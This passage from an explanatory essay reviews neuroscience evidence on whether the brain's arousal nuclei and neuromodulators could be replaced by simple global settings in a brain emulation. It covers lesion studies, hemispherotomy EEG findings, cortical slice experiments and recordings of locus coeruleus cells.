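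Genetic methods are cleaner. Mice without the gene for dopamine beta-hydroxylase, the enzyme that turns dopamine into noradrenaline, make no noradrenaline. Most die in the womb, but some survive if given, before birth, a substance the body can convert to noradrenaline without the enzyme. One group of researchers found that these mice slept and woke normally as adults, while another found that they were awake two hours less each day. Sudden loss in adulthood does little more harm. Silencing the locus coeruleus with light reduced waking only slightly, and only at night, when mice are active.

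The clearest deficit appears after something disturbs the animal. *In vivo cell type-specific CRISPR knockdown of dopamine beta hydroxylase* (2018) describes mice in which researchers had disrupted the dopamine beta hydroxylase gene in the locus coeruleus, so that it could no longer make noradrenaline. Bedding that smelled of rats woke all the mice within ten minutes, but the altered mice then went back to sleep while the others stayed awake. An emulation with a fixed noradrenaline setting would have a similar fault.

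A few people are born without dopamine beta-hydroxylase, the enzyme that makes noradrenaline. Their blood pressure falls sharply when they stand, often causing them to faint, but they are awake and can describe how they feel. In 2011 Marieke Jepma and colleagues gave five of them a broad set of cognitive tests, with and without medication that restores noradrenaline. Off medication, they had trouble attending to events that followed each other quickly, but they otherwise showed no substantial impairment compared with ten healthy people. This is the best evidence that human consciousness does not need noradrenaline. It probably understates the effect of a sudden loss, because these patients' brains developed without the chemical, and Jepma and colleagues suggest that other neuromodulators have taken over its functions. The tests also measured thinking much more than feeling.

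Removing serotonin, if anything, increases waking. Mice bred with almost no serotonin in the brain spend more time awake than normal mice, partly because they cannot keep warm. When housed at 33 °C, they sleep and wake normally. *Ablation of Central Serotonergic Neurons Decreased REM Sleep and Attenuated Arousal Response* (2018) reports that mice whose serotonin neurons had been killed responded strongly to a new cage for the first hour, then spent less time awake than other mice for the rest of the day. *Wake-activated neuronal populations that regulate sleep drive* (2026) describes cells in the median raphe, some releasing serotonin and others GABA, that build up the need for sleep. Inhibiting both kinds together cut sleep by nearly 70 per cent. A builder who treated serotonin simply as a signal for wakefulness would therefore get part of its effect backwards.

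The results for dopamine are harder to interpret. Mice that cannot make it barely move, and soon die unless they receive levodopa, which the body converts to dopamine. When researchers withhold the levodopa, the mice are still awake and respond to stimuli, but nobody has recorded their EEG for long enough to say how much they sleep. Inhibiting the dopamine cells of the ventral tegmental area, or a separate group in the dorsal raphe, cuts waking by about 30 per cent. Mice with silenced ventral tegmental cells also spent much less time awake when offered tasty food, introduced to a female or exposed to a predator's smell. These situations all give a mouse something to want or fear, so dopamine may matter more for affect than for consciousness as such. However, the experiments measured how long the mice stayed awake, and the mice may have wanted the food or feared the predator as much as ever.

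Histamine and orexin mostly keep waking continuous. *Genetic lesioning of histamine neurons increases sleep–wake fragmentation* (2019) reports that killing nearly 85 per cent of the histamine cells in mice left the overall sleep–wake cycle intact but fragmented both waking and sleep. People with narcolepsy, most of whom lack orexin, also sleep a normal amount in total, but in fragments.

Losing acetylcholine changes the EEG more than losing any other transmitter. Atropine, which blocks one of the two families of acetylcholine receptor, produces slow, sleep-like waves in animals that remain awake and excitable. Low doses also slow the EEG in people, who become low in mood and struggle with complex mental tasks but can still hold a conversation. High doses cause drowsiness and then coma. Since people can talk sensibly while their cortex produces slow waves, such waves may not mean that consciousness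 was lost in the many animal experiments that rely on the EEG. Destroying the brainstem's acetylcholine cells has less effect. In one study of cats, lesions in the region that contains these cells reduced REM sleep without changing the total amount of waking. In other studies, small lesions of the pedunculopontine nucleus left the amount of waking unchanged, while larger ones moderately reduced it.

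Blanco-Centurion and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Saporin-Induced Lesions of Three Arousal Populations*, tested whether each system can compensate for the loss of the others. They used three toxins to attack the acetylcholine cells of the basal forebrain, the histamine cells and the locus coeruleus in the same rats. Three weeks later, the rats were awake for as much of the day as before, although those with all three lesions slept more around the time the lights went off. Kaur and Saper (2019), in *Neural Circuitry Underlying Waking Up to Hypercapnia*, summarise similar work in cats and rats, in which combined lesions of the brainstem cells that release acetylcholine, noradrenaline and serotonin also changed waking very little. But the triple lesion spared serotonin, dopamine, orexin and the brainstem's glutamate cells, and three weeks leaves time for recovery.

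### Dreaming with two systems nearly silent

Healthy people undergo a milder version of these experiments every night in REM sleep, when their noradrenaline and serotonin cells nearly stop firing. People woken from REM sleep sometimes report frightening dreams, which would be hard to explain if affect required these cells to fire.

The cells are active again by the time the dreamer gives a report, so the fear could have arisen on waking. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, can make prearranged eye movements while still in REM sleep. These signals are good evidence of awareness during the dream, but they don't establish how the dream felt. Some noradrenaline and serotonin may also remain in the tissue after the cells fall quiet.

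The brain also relies on its arousal system during REM sleep. The acetylcholine cells stay active, and REM sleep depends on them and on glutamate cells in the pons. *Pontine control of rapid eye movement sleep and fear memory* (2023) reports an experiment that killed the glutamate cells in one small part of the pons, the sublaterodorsal nucleus, in five mice. The mice then had no REM sleep and were awake for 34 minutes per hour, compared with 26 in normal mice. In another experiment, mice given a drug that removed their dopamine and much of their noradrenaline stayed awake but never entered REM sleep.

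Holding an emulation's noradrenaline and serotonin settings near zero would probably not prevent experience, or even fear, if everything else in the model behaved as it does in a dreaming brain. Dreams provide much less evidence about the effect of holding every setting near zero.

### The parabrachial nucleus

A 2011 experiment by Patrick Fuller and colleagues seemed to find irreplaceable cells. They injected rats with saporin, a cell poison, attached to orexin. They meant the orexin to guide the poison to cells with orexin receptors, but it killed many kinds of neurons. Rats that lost much of the parabrachial nucleus and some neighbouring tissue became comatose, and their cortex produced waves slower than one per second. Rats that lost almost the whole thalamus spent normal amounts of time asleep and awake. Large lesions of the basal forebrain caused coma after about a week. Fuller and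 colleagues proposed that the vital signal runs from the parabrachial area to the basal forebrain and on to the cortex, largely bypassing the thalamus.

Others have not found so large an effect. Researchers studying taste and breathing had already destroyed the parabrachial nucleus on both sides in many animals without ever reporting coma. Grady and colleagues know of no other report of coma after a basal forebrain lesion, and of no focal lesion anywhere that has caused coma in mice. In an earlier study, cats with damage in the upper, outer part of the pons did fall into a coma for 12 to 48 hours, but at first they took only two or three breaths a minute, which could have caused the coma. Any lesion of the parabrachial nucleus raises the same concern, because the nucleus helps control breathing.

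Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Medial Parabrachial Nucleus Is Essential in Controlling Wakefulness in Rats*, used a reversible method. They used a virus to give parabrachial neurons an artificial channel that opens in response to a drug, ivermectin, and quiets the cell. In six rats, the drug reduced waking over the next ten hours to 58 per cent of its usual amount. That is a larger effect than most experiments on the classic transmitters have produced, but it isn't coma, and "essential" in the title is a strong word when so much waking remained. The virus may have missed some of the neurons, though, and a few working ones might be enough to sustain waking.

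Activating cells in the medial part of the same region worked much better. When Xu and colleagues did this with a drug, rats stayed awake for about ten hours and did not make up the lost sleep afterwards. Activating the lateral part did not affect normal waking, but this part may serve as an alarm. Kaur and Saper describe a group of glutamate cells there that wake mice when carbon dioxide builds up. With these cells silenced, the mice slept through half the carbon dioxide trials, but sounds and touch woke them as easily as before.

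Studies of specific cell types in other areas have found the same pattern. *Differential Role of Pontomedullary Glutamatergic Neuronal Populations in Sleep-Wake Control* (2019) reports that exciting glutamate cells near the facial nerve's nucleus increased the share of time mice spent awake over four hours from 40 to 75 per cent. Removing cells usually has a smaller effect. *The Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis–Deep Mesencephalic Nucleus Circuit* (2025) describes killing glutamate cells in the deep mesencephalic nucleus, part of the midbrain's reticular formation. The mice spent their usual amounts of time asleep and awake, but took longer to wake when researchers stimulated a forebrain region involved in emotion.

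### Many groups or one missing group

Grady and colleagues offer two main explanations for why crude cuts cause coma but precise lesions mostly don't. The first is that many cell groups work together to keep the brain awake. Losing any one of them has little effect because the rest compensate, so coma occurs only when most are lost at once. The second is that wakefulness depends on a particular set of neurons in the upper brainstem, which nobody has yet removed cleanly. They favour the second for two reasons. Moving a cut forward by a few millimetres turns a normal EEG into a comatose one, whereas a network spread through the brainstem ought to fail gradually. The lesions that cause coma in humans also converge on one small area.

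Both reasons are weaker than they look. Fibres from many cell groups pass close together through the upper pons and midbrain, so damage there would cause a sudden loss of consciousness even if no single group were decisive. The area of damage shared by Parvizi and Damasio's patients included both the fibres and several nuclei, so it doesn't show whether one group is decisive. Evidence from head injuries suggests that none is. According to *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury*, recovery from coma depends on which combination of arousal nuclei has small bleeds, not on any one nucleus.

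The triple lesions count against the simplest version of the first explanation, in which the classic transmitters compensate for one another, but not against a version that includes the glutamate cells. The list of candidates is still growing. Maciel, Malcey and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacological and non-pharmacological methods of inducing wakefulness activate distinct neural populations*, mapped cells active during drug-induced and ordinary waking across the mouse brain. They highlight nine structures beneath the cortex, including parts of the amygdala and of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, neither of which belongs to the classic arousal system. Settling the matter would require removing the parabrachial glutamate cells completely and selectively, then also removing the neighbouring groups one at a time until the animals became comatose.

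So far, there is strong evidence that consciousness does not depend on any single classic neuromodulator, but little evidence about what happens when all of them are lost together. A builder could probably simplify noradrenaline, serotonin or histamine without making the emulation unconscious. The more serious risk is that a builder replacing "the neuromodulatory nuclei" with settings might leave out the glutamate cells by mistake.

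### If the vital signal is fast

Glutamate carries fast transmission between neurons. Xu and colleagues found that parabrachial fibres in slices of rat brain excite cells in the basal forebrain and hypothalamus, and that drugs blocking glutamate receptors abolish the effect. Kaur and Saper report that deleting the gene that lets lateral parabrachial cells release glutamate delayed mice's waking in response to carbon dioxide as much as killing the cells did. If the neurons that consciousness depends on turn out to signal with glutamate in this way, a global setting that changes gain is the wrong replacement for them.

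Raising a neuron's gain does not make up for lost excitation when its input is below the threshold, because a higher gain then pushes its output closer to zero. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 0.5 might lose its excitation from the brainstem and be left with an input of only 0.2. Its output would be about 0.23 at a gain of 4 and about 0.002 at a gain of 20. Restoring 0.3 of excitatory input would bring the output back to 0.5 at either gain. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 would have exactly the same effect, so a single number could still replace the brainstem's input, provided that it represents the missing excitation and the exact timing of the spikes does not matter.

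Precise timing may not matter much for waking itself. When Xu and colleagues stimulated medial parabrachial cells with 20 flashes of light a second, sleeping rats woke after 2.75 seconds on average, by which time each cell had received about 55 flashes. This delay suggests that the brain adds up the excitation over many spikes, and a signal updated several times a second might follow the total well enough. The targets of the excitation are harder to simplify. Light delivered to the parabrachial fibres in the basal forebrain or lateral hypothalamus kept rats awake, while the same light delivered to fibres in one part of the thalamus had no effect, although those fibres excited the cells there too. In the basal forebrain, the cells that responded were GABA cells, which inhibit their own targets. Giving every neuron in the model the same extra excitation would therefore not reproduce the change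 that woke the rats.

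## Can a substitute signal wake a cortex cut off from the brainstem?

Lesion experiments show which parts a brain can do without. Emulation builders also need to know whether a cortex that has lost its arousal input will wake up if given a much simpler signal instead. Surgeons isolate living cortex when they treat severe epilepsy, and physiologists isolate it by cutting slices from animal brains. Researchers have also tried to rouse anaesthetised animals and people with drugs that imitate or boost one of the missing neuromodulators.

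### Isolated hemispheres in children who are awake

Hemispherotomy is an operation for severe epilepsy that arises in one half of the brain. The surgeon cuts the fibres that join a hemisphere, or a large part of one, to the brainstem, the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the opposite hemisphere, but leaves the tissue in the skull with its blood supply, so the isolated cortex stays alive. The patient relies on the other hemisphere, while the isolated cortex receives no sensory input, except smell in some patients, and cannot move any part of the body.

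*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEGs from ten awake children before surgery and 7 to 35 months after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes of one hemisphere in the other three. After surgery, waves slower than two per second became stronger over the isolated cortex in all ten.

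The researchers also measured how steeply the EEG's power falls as frequency rises. If power is proportional to fᵏ, where f is the frequency, then k = −2 means that waves at 10 Hz have a hundredth of the power of waves at 1 Hz, and k = −3 means a thousandth. A more negative k indicates a slower EEG. Because k depends less than raw power does on how much living tissue lies under the electrodes, it is useful when disease has shrunk the cortex. Earlier studies had found strongly negative values in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and the vegetative state. In the isolated cortex, k fell in every child, to an average between the values for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep in 44 healthy children. In the connected hemisphere, k stayed close to the waking range.

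That hemisphere had also lost its link to the other hemisphere, yet its EEG did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the slowing comes mainly from the loss of input from below the cortex. But the operation cuts off the thalamus and all the sensory signals it relays, as well as the arousal nuclei, so several of these losses could explain the slowing. Animal experiments reviewed by Grady and colleagues suggest that more than one of them matters. Cats that had lost almost the whole thalamus were awake and moving within three days, but their EEG did not show a waking pattern for ten days. In other animals, destroying the basal forebrain slowed the EEG of the hemisphere on the same side without causing coma.

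The isolated cortex's activity also differed from normal sleep. It produced no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates in normal sleep, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's. Slow waves don't prove unconsciousness. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have very strong slow waves while awake, and sleepers woken from the deepest stage sometimes report dreams, although about 70 per cent in one large survey reported no experience. Colombo and colleagues conclude only that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced.

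The children's isolated cortex was still producing slow waves up to three years after the operation, which may be the most useful result for someone building an emulation. Some animals recover a wake-like EEG within a month of a cut through the midbrain, but that cut leaves the cortex connected to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain. The children's cortex had lost those connections too. The comparison is loose because the children's cortex was diseased and its EEG was already slightly slow before the operation. Still, someone who emulated only the cortex would have little reason to expect it to wake up by itself, however long the emulation ran.

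### Networks that survive isolation

Brain scans of people who have had the same operation seem to support a more hopeful view. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people remember, daydream or think about the future. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity indirectly through blood oxygen. They picked a point in the network towards the back of the brain and calculated where else the signal rose and fell with the signal there.

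Only eight of the 26 patients had an isolated hemisphere intact enough for this analysis. In those eight, activity at the chosen point still rose and fell with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, much as it did in 24 healthy people. Normally some temporal and frontal areas become quieter as the default-mode network becomes more active, but this negative correlation was weaker in the isolated hemispheres, as it is under anaesthesia. Bauer and colleagues consider default-mode activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, so on their view the isolated hemispheres meet one of several conditions.

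Even that may be an overstatement. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network persists in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma, and that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it in people having vivid experiences.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different timescales. Bauer and colleagues kept only fluctuations between 0.009 and 0.08 Hz, with cycles of roughly 12 to 110 seconds. The slow waves in the children's EEGs each lasted between half a second and two seconds. A hemisphere could produce sleep-like waves every second or so while activity in its regions rose and fell together over a minute or so. The EEG is the better guide to whether cortex is awake, because waking and deep sleep differ clearly on the timescale it covers.

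Shared blood flow can also make disconnected brain regions look connected. For *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues scanned two boys about three years after surgery. Blood flow in their isolated hemispheres was about 37 and 76 per cent of the average in healthy children, but the usual networks were still detectable. In one boy, the isolated hemisphere's signal also correlated with the cerebellum's, even though the surgeon had cut the pathway between them. This correlation disappeared when the researchers removed the signal of a large vein that drains both halves of the brain. The networks within the isolated hemisphere remained after this correction, so shared blood probably doesn't explain them.

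Blauwblomme and colleagues trained a computer classifier to distinguish 26 minimally conscious patients from 19 vegetative ones, then applied it to the older boy's scans. It gave the isolated hemisphere a probability of 0.65 of belonging with the minimally conscious group, and the connected hemisphere 0.96. These figures measure which group each hemisphere resembled, not how likely it was to be conscious. The label "minimally conscious" was plainly wrong for the connected hemisphere, since the boy attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, but the classifier had no higher category. The lower score does show that the isolated hemisphere looked more like a vegetative patient's brain than the connected one did.

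### Bathing a slice in two chemicals

In *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks*, D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues (2017) tried to replace the missing signal, which none of the studies above did. They used slices of ferret visual cortex 0.4 millimetres thick, which have no thalamus, brainstem or sensory input. Left alone, the neurons in a slice repeatedly fired together for about 0.3 seconds and then fell silent for nearly five.

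The researchers bathed 14 slices in noradrenaline (50 micromolar) and carbachol (0.5 micromolar), a drug that imitates acetylcholine. This is a very crude signal, because every cell gets the same dose all the time. Irregular activity at two or three cycles per second replaced the long silences, with more of the fast waves typical of waking.

To test whether noradrenaline and carbachol let the cells influence one another for longer, the researchers gave each slice a series of brief electrical pulses and recorded the response at 16 points. They turned the average response into a grid of ones and zeros, marking where and when firing differed from its usual level, and measured how hard the grid was to compress. A repetitive grid compresses easily and scores low. A similar index of human responses to magnetic pulses separates waking people from people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. The score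 averaged 0.103 in untreated slices and 0.184 in slices treated with the two drugs. A single pulse could affect firing in the treated slices for up to two seconds, compared with about a quarter of a second before treatment.

Extra excitation did not have the same effect. Kainate, a drug that activates some glutamate receptors, raised firing to more than two and a half times its original rate, a bigger increase than the other two drugs produced. But the score was only 0.117, not reliably different from that of untreated slices. In slices from other cortical areas, kainate did raise the score, but less than noradrenaline and carbachol did.

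The likely reason lies in the cells' potassium channels. As a neuron fires, potassium currents build up and eventually silence it, and the silence wipes out the effects of whatever started the firing. Noradrenaline and carbachol reduce these currents, while kainate mostly leaves them alone. A simple gain curve cannot represent this, because its output depends only on the present input. A builder could add a term for fatigue, a, which grows with the neuron's own output:

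output = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(I − a − θ)))

τ da/dt = −a + b × output

If I = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and g = 20, the output starts at 0.98. As fatigue builds up, the output falls to about 0.43 with b = 0.5, but only to about 0.90 with b = 0.1. In a network of neurons that excite one another, strong fatigue can stop the activity completely for a while. A single global number that lowers b would therefore imitate the drugs better than one that adds excitation.

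D'Andola and colleagues state that the score has no bearing on consciousness when measured in a slice. Work on simpler tissue supports their caution. *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* reports that carbachol also suppresses slow rhythms in cultures of cortical neurons that have wired themselves together at random, so abolishing slow waves evidently doesn't require anything like the organisation of a real cortex. *Rhythmic network activity in human brain slices* reports that acetylcholine also breaks up slow waves in slices of human cortex, so the effect seems to extend to humans.

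### Waking rats that are still breathing anaesthetic

Experiments on whole animals can show whether a substitute signal restores behaviour as well as electrical activity. In experiments first published in 2018, University of Michigan researchers anaesthetised rats with sevoflurane, a gas also used in human surgery, at 1.9 to 2.4 per cent of the air they breathed. The rats lost the righting reflex, which turns an animal over when it is laid on its back. After 75 minutes, the researchers delivered carbachol or noradrenaline through a fine probe to a small area of cortex for twelve and a half minutes, without turning down the gas.

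Carbachol in the prefrontal cortex woke the rats. All of them righted themselves or clearly tried to, and four of the eleven became fully mobile. Carbachol in the parietal cortex, further back, did not wake any, and neither did noradrenaline in either area, even at four times the concentration.

*Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (Pal, Li and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the EEG recordings and found that they did not match the rats' behaviour. All four treatments weakened the slow waves and made the EEG more complex. On a scale where the waking level was about 1.0, complexity over the frontal cortex rose from 0.70 to 1.0 in the rats that woke. It also rose, from 0.78 to 0.97, in the rats given carbachol in the parietal cortex, even though they lay still. In the rats that woke, fast activity in different parts of the cortex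 remained as poorly coordinated as it had been under anaesthesia, and coordination recovered only after the gas was off.

This is a warning for anyone who plans to adjust an emulation's global settings until its simulated EEG looks awake, because that method would have given the wrong answer in three of the four groups of rats. However, the rats were in a sealed chamber, so nobody could touch them to test their responses, and an animal that didn't move on its own might still have been rousable. Pal and colleagues also measured the complexity of spontaneous activity, not the complexity of the response to a pulse. In the ferret slices, kainate made spontaneous activity more irregular than noradrenaline and carbachol did, but left the response to a pulse simple. Testing the response to a pulse might therefore have distinguished the rats that woke from the rats that didn't.

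The effect of carbachol depends on the dose as well as the injection site. In *Carbachol and Nicotine in Prefrontal Cortex Have Differential Effects on Sleep-Wake States*, injecting 1 millimolar carbachol into the prefrontal cortex of eight unanaesthetised rats increased the time they spent awake. At 10 millimolar, four sleeping rats woke immediately and had seizures, so the researchers stopped using that dose.

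### Borrowing the brain's own nuclei

Sevoflurane suppresses the arousal nuclei but doesn't remove them or cut their fibres, so the carbachol may have worked by reactivating them. George Mashour, one of the Michigan researchers, suggested this to Medical Xpress (2018), describing the prefrontal cortex as a possible "gateway" to arousal centres that are too small and too dangerous to treat directly. The rats' brain chemistry is also consistent with this. When they woke, acetylcholine in the prefrontal cortex rose about fivefold. The probe was delivering carbachol, not acetylcholine, so the rats' own cells must have released the extra acetylcholine, and most of the fibres that release it in the cortex come from the basal forebrain.

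The prefrontal cortex seems to contribute to waking. *Inactivation of Prefrontal Cortex Delays Emergence From Sevoflurane Anesthesia* reports that rats take longer to wake when this region is inactivated. But the rats' arousal nuclei were working, so the result does not show that the cortex can wake without them.

The clearest human example has the same limitation. In 2000, Pascal Meuret and colleagues gave healthy volunteers the intravenous anaesthetic propofol until they stopped responding to commands. With the propofol still running, they injected 28 micrograms per kilogram of physostigmine, which slows the breakdown of acetylcholine. Nine of eleven volunteers regained consciousness. Physostigmine did not restore consciousness in six others who first received scopolamine, which blocks one family of acetylcholine receptors, so acetylcholine was probably responsible.

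Physostigmine blocks the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down instead of acting on the receptors as acetylcholine does, so it has the most effect where cells are already releasing acetylcholine. An injection into the bloodstream carries the drug to the whole brain, but the volunteers' own nuclei still determined where and when acetylcholine appeared, and the drug amplified the result. It therefore did not act as a single global setting. The equivalent in an emulation would be to multiply the output of a detailed model of the basal forebrain by a constant, which doesn't help a builder who has left the basal forebrain out.

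Amantadine, a drug that increases dopamine signalling among other effects, has helped people with lasting brain damage. In 2012, Joseph Giacino and colleagues published a trial of 184 patients who were vegetative or minimally conscious 4 to 16 weeks after a head injury. Half took amantadine for four weeks and half took a placebo. Those on amantadine recovered faster during treatment, by about a quarter of a point more per week on a 29-point disability scale. Their progress slowed when they stopped taking it, and two weeks later the two groups had improved by about the same amount overall.

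This is good evidence that a drug spread through the whole brain can speed up recovery, but weak evidence that it can replace an arousal system. Vegetative and minimally conscious patients already have periods of wakefulness, so enough of their arousal nuclei must have survived to wake them. Many patients on placebo also improved. The scale measures disability, from eye opening to fitness for work, so faster recovery on it could reflect better movement or attention as much as a change in consciousness.

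### After a cut through the midbrain

The fairest test would use an animal whose forebrain is completely cut off from the brainstem, and older experiments came close. Grady and colleagues report that acetylcholine can activate the EEG of an animal after a cut through the midbrain, and that electrical stimulation of the basal forebrain can do the same in comatose cats. Both signals are very simple, and neither can have worked by activating the brainstem's nuclei, because the cut had separated them from the cortex.

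However, acetylcholine failed when researchers placed it directly on cortex that had lost its connections, although the same method works in intact animals. Grady and colleagues take this to mean that acetylcholine acts somewhere in the forebrain below the cortex. Stimulating the basal forebrain did work, which fits that explanation.

The ferret slices seem to contradict this result, since they were cut off from the rest of the brain and still responded to carbachol and noradrenaline. Several differences could account for this. A bath soaks a thin slice from both sides, whereas a drop on the surface of the brain may not reach the deeper layers, where the slow waves tend to begin. The cortex breaks down acetylcholine within moments but carbachol very slowly. The slices also received noradrenaline, and the isolated cortex did not. Nobody appears to have settled which difference matters, though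 repeating the old test with the drugs and doses that worked in slices would be fairly easy.

The midbrain experiments also measured the EEG, which was a poor guide to whether the anaesthetised rats had woken. Crude signals have produced wake-like electrical activity in slices and severed forebrains. They have also restored waking behaviour in whole animals and people, but these still had their own arousal nuclei. No experiment described here has restored waking behaviour with a crude signal after removing all of those nuclei.

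In an emulation, where the signal is applied may matter more than how detailed it is. Carbachol woke rats when applied to one part of the cortex but not another, and after a midbrain cut, the basal forebrain responded but isolated cortex did not. An emulation that modeled the basal forebrain and hypothalamus in detail, and replaced only the brainstem's input to them with a few numbers, would be much closer to the cases in which simple signals have worked than one that applied the same numbers directly to the cortex.

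## Do these nuclei send the brain one message or many?

A builder who replaces a nucleus with one number assumes that its cells send every region the same signal at the same time. If they don't, the model needs several channels. If they do but the regions respond differently, one signal, weighted by each region's receptors, might be enough. Researchers have found examples of both cases, mostly in mice and rats.

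### Predicting the cortex from the pupil

An animal's pupils widen as it becomes more alert. In *Arousal as a universal embedding for spatiotemporal brain dynamics* (2025), a team led by Ryan Raut of Washington University in St. Louis tested whether pupil size alone could predict activity across the cortex. They used cameras to record calcium in neurons, metabolism and blood oxygen across the surface of awake mice's brains. A model given only the pupil measurements accurately predicted how all three changed over seconds. According to WashU's *Brain's dynamics can be accurately tracked from a mouse's eyes*, the model worked even in regions with no direct connection to eye function.

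The model used a time-delay embedding, which combines the latest measurement of the pupil's width with earlier ones. The earlier measurements help because a pupil of a given width may be widening or narrowing, and the cortex may be in a different state in each case. The result therefore supports a small set of linked variables more than it supports the single m of a simple feedback signal.

 

Simpler comparisons give weaker results. *Cortical Networks Relating to Arousal Are Differentially Coupled to Neural Activity* reports that in mice the correlation between pupil size and cortical voltage reached 0.6 in parts of the somatosensory and auditory cortex, but averaged zero in the outer part of the motor cortex. Even where the correlation is 0.6, pupil size explains only 36 per cent of the variance in voltage. A region with zero correlation could still respond to arousal, because its activity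 might rise and then fall as the pupil widens.

Predicting cortical activity from pupil size also doesn't identify what drives that activity. Pupil size accurately predicts only a small fraction of the locus coeruleus's moment-to-moment firing. In *Arousal elicits a brain-wide hemodynamic wave independent of locus coeruleus noradrenergic tone*, Martinez de Paz, Mayer and colleagues (2026) used ultrasound to track changes in blood flow that spread from deep structures to the cortex when mice became aroused. Raising or lowering locus coeruleus activity with light changed the strength of the blood signals but left their relation to arousal largely intact. A single process may well organise much of the brain's slow activity, but someone building an emulation can't assume that this process is the output of any one nucleus.

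### What the axons have in common

Collins, Francis and colleagues (2023) measured the nuclei's output more directly in *Cholinergic and noradrenergic axonal activity contains a behavioral-state signal*. They imaged calcium in axons in the cortex of awake mice that were free to rest or run on a wheel, covering 397 segments of acetylcholine axons from the basal forebrain and 283 segments of noradrenaline axons from the locus coeruleus. Both kinds of axon became more active when the mice moved their whiskers or faces.

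The average correlation between two segments was 0.54 for acetylcholine and 0.44 for noradrenaline, and it hardly changed with distance, even between segments several millimetres apart. If each segment's recorded activity is the sum of a shared signal and unrelated activity of its own, in the same proportions everywhere, the average correlation equals the shared fraction of the variance. About 54 per cent of the variance in the acetylcholine recordings and 44 per cent in the noradrenaline recordings would then be shared.

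The mice's visible behaviour explained less than that. Pupil size, walking speed and facial movements together explained 33.3 per cent of the variance in the acetylcholine axons' activity, and whisker movements alone explained 24.1 per cent. The two-thirds that all these measures left unexplained could include shared signals unrelated to this behaviour, signals specific to particular axons, and measurement error.

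Measurement error probably explains much of the variation between axons. Two segments of the same axon should carry the same spikes, yet their recordings agreed well only for changes slower than about one per second. When Collins and colleagues removed the shared signal, the average correlation between segments fell to 0.03 for acetylcholine and 0.07 for noradrenaline. The remaining correlations were distributed much like those from axons filled with a dye that doesn't respond to activity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the axons broadcast a shared signal, but it doesn't establish how much else they carry.

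Even this broadcast needs more than one number. When a mouse moved its whiskers for more than five seconds, acetylcholine activity was still at 93 per cent of its peak two to three seconds after the movement began, while noradrenaline activity had dropped to 11 per cent. Both also changed when mice that were otherwise resting briefly twitched their whiskers. A constant signal could therefore be wrong even for a minute of rest, although the effect of such small changes on the rest of the brain is unclear.

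### Where each cell's axon goes

Older tracing work seemed to support the idea that the locus coeruleus broadcasts one message widely. In *Viral-genetic tracing of the input-output organization of a central noradrenaline circuit*, Schwarz, Miyamichi and colleagues (2015) used viruses to label mouse locus coeruleus cells by where they projected. Cells projecting to different regions received mostly similar inputs. Cells labelled through one target also had axons in every other region examined, although some smaller groups had more specific connections.

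This method labels many cells at once, so it can show that a group of cells reaches the whole brain, but not whether any single cell does. Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, traced 132 mouse cells individually. Their axons averaged 34 centimetres, and the longest reached 70, but most cells projected mainly to one part of the nervous system. Cells near the top of the nucleus tended to supply the forebrain, and cells near the bottom the hindbrain and spinal cord.

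The axons filled large areas of the cortex and did not appear to target regions with related functions. This helps reconcile the tracing with Collins and colleagues' recordings, which came only from the cortex and so mostly from cells near the top of the nucleus. Noradrenaline could be fairly uniform across the cortex and still change differently in the spinal cord.

It is hard to say how many channels a model would need. Su and colleagues also examined gene activity in 4,743 noradrenaline cells and found one continuous gradient, not separate types. A builder could divide the gradient into two or three channels, but the boundaries would be arbitrary. Alternatively, the builder could give each target a signal that depends on where in the nucleus the cells that supply it are located.

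### Cells that fire separately

Recordings from 3,164 pairs of locus coeruleus cells in rats showed almost no correlation between the two cells' firing rates. Only about 15 per cent of pairs fired in synchrony. Even fluctuations slower than one per second, where Collins and colleagues saw the strongest agreement, were not synchronised. But the rats were anaesthetised, and the cells may fire together much more when an animal is awake and moving.

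In *Noradrenergic locus coeruleus ensembles evoke different states in rat prefrontal cortex* (2020), Noei, Zouridis and colleagues identified groups of cells that became active at different times, and found four patterns of electrical activity in the prefrontal cortex around those times. The published version, *Distinct ensembles in the noradrenergic locus coeruleus* (2022), replaces "evoke" in the title with "are associated with", which is sensible because activity in the cortex could also influence which group fires.

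Su and colleagues recorded noradrenaline cells in awake mice that had to choose between two water spouts whose chances of giving a reward kept changing. Just after the cue to choose, 240 of 241 cells fired more, so the response to the cue was almost a pure broadcast.

The cells differed more when the mice switched spouts or learned the result. Cells near the top of the nucleus tended to fire more when a mouse switched. The noradrenaline axons in the frontal cortex also tracked the reward prediction error. Other cells responded to a missing reward whether or not the mouse had expected one. Position within the nucleus explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in how cells responded to switching, so channels based on position alone would miss most of that variation.

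In Doya's theory, dopamine carries the prediction error. If an emulation used noradrenaline only to control how reliably it picks the best option, it would leave out a signal that the frontal cortex may use to learn.

Experiments on fear in rats are clearer evidence for separate channels. Locus coeruleus cells that project to the amygdala, a region important for fear, helped rats learn that a tone predicted a shock. A separate group that projects to the medial prefrontal cortex helped them stop responding fearfully once the shocks had ended. Tones that signalled danger or safety activated limited groups of cells, whereas the shocks activated most of the nucleus. The nucleus can therefore send a broad signal in an emergency and more selective ones at other times.

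### Serotonin and acetylcholine

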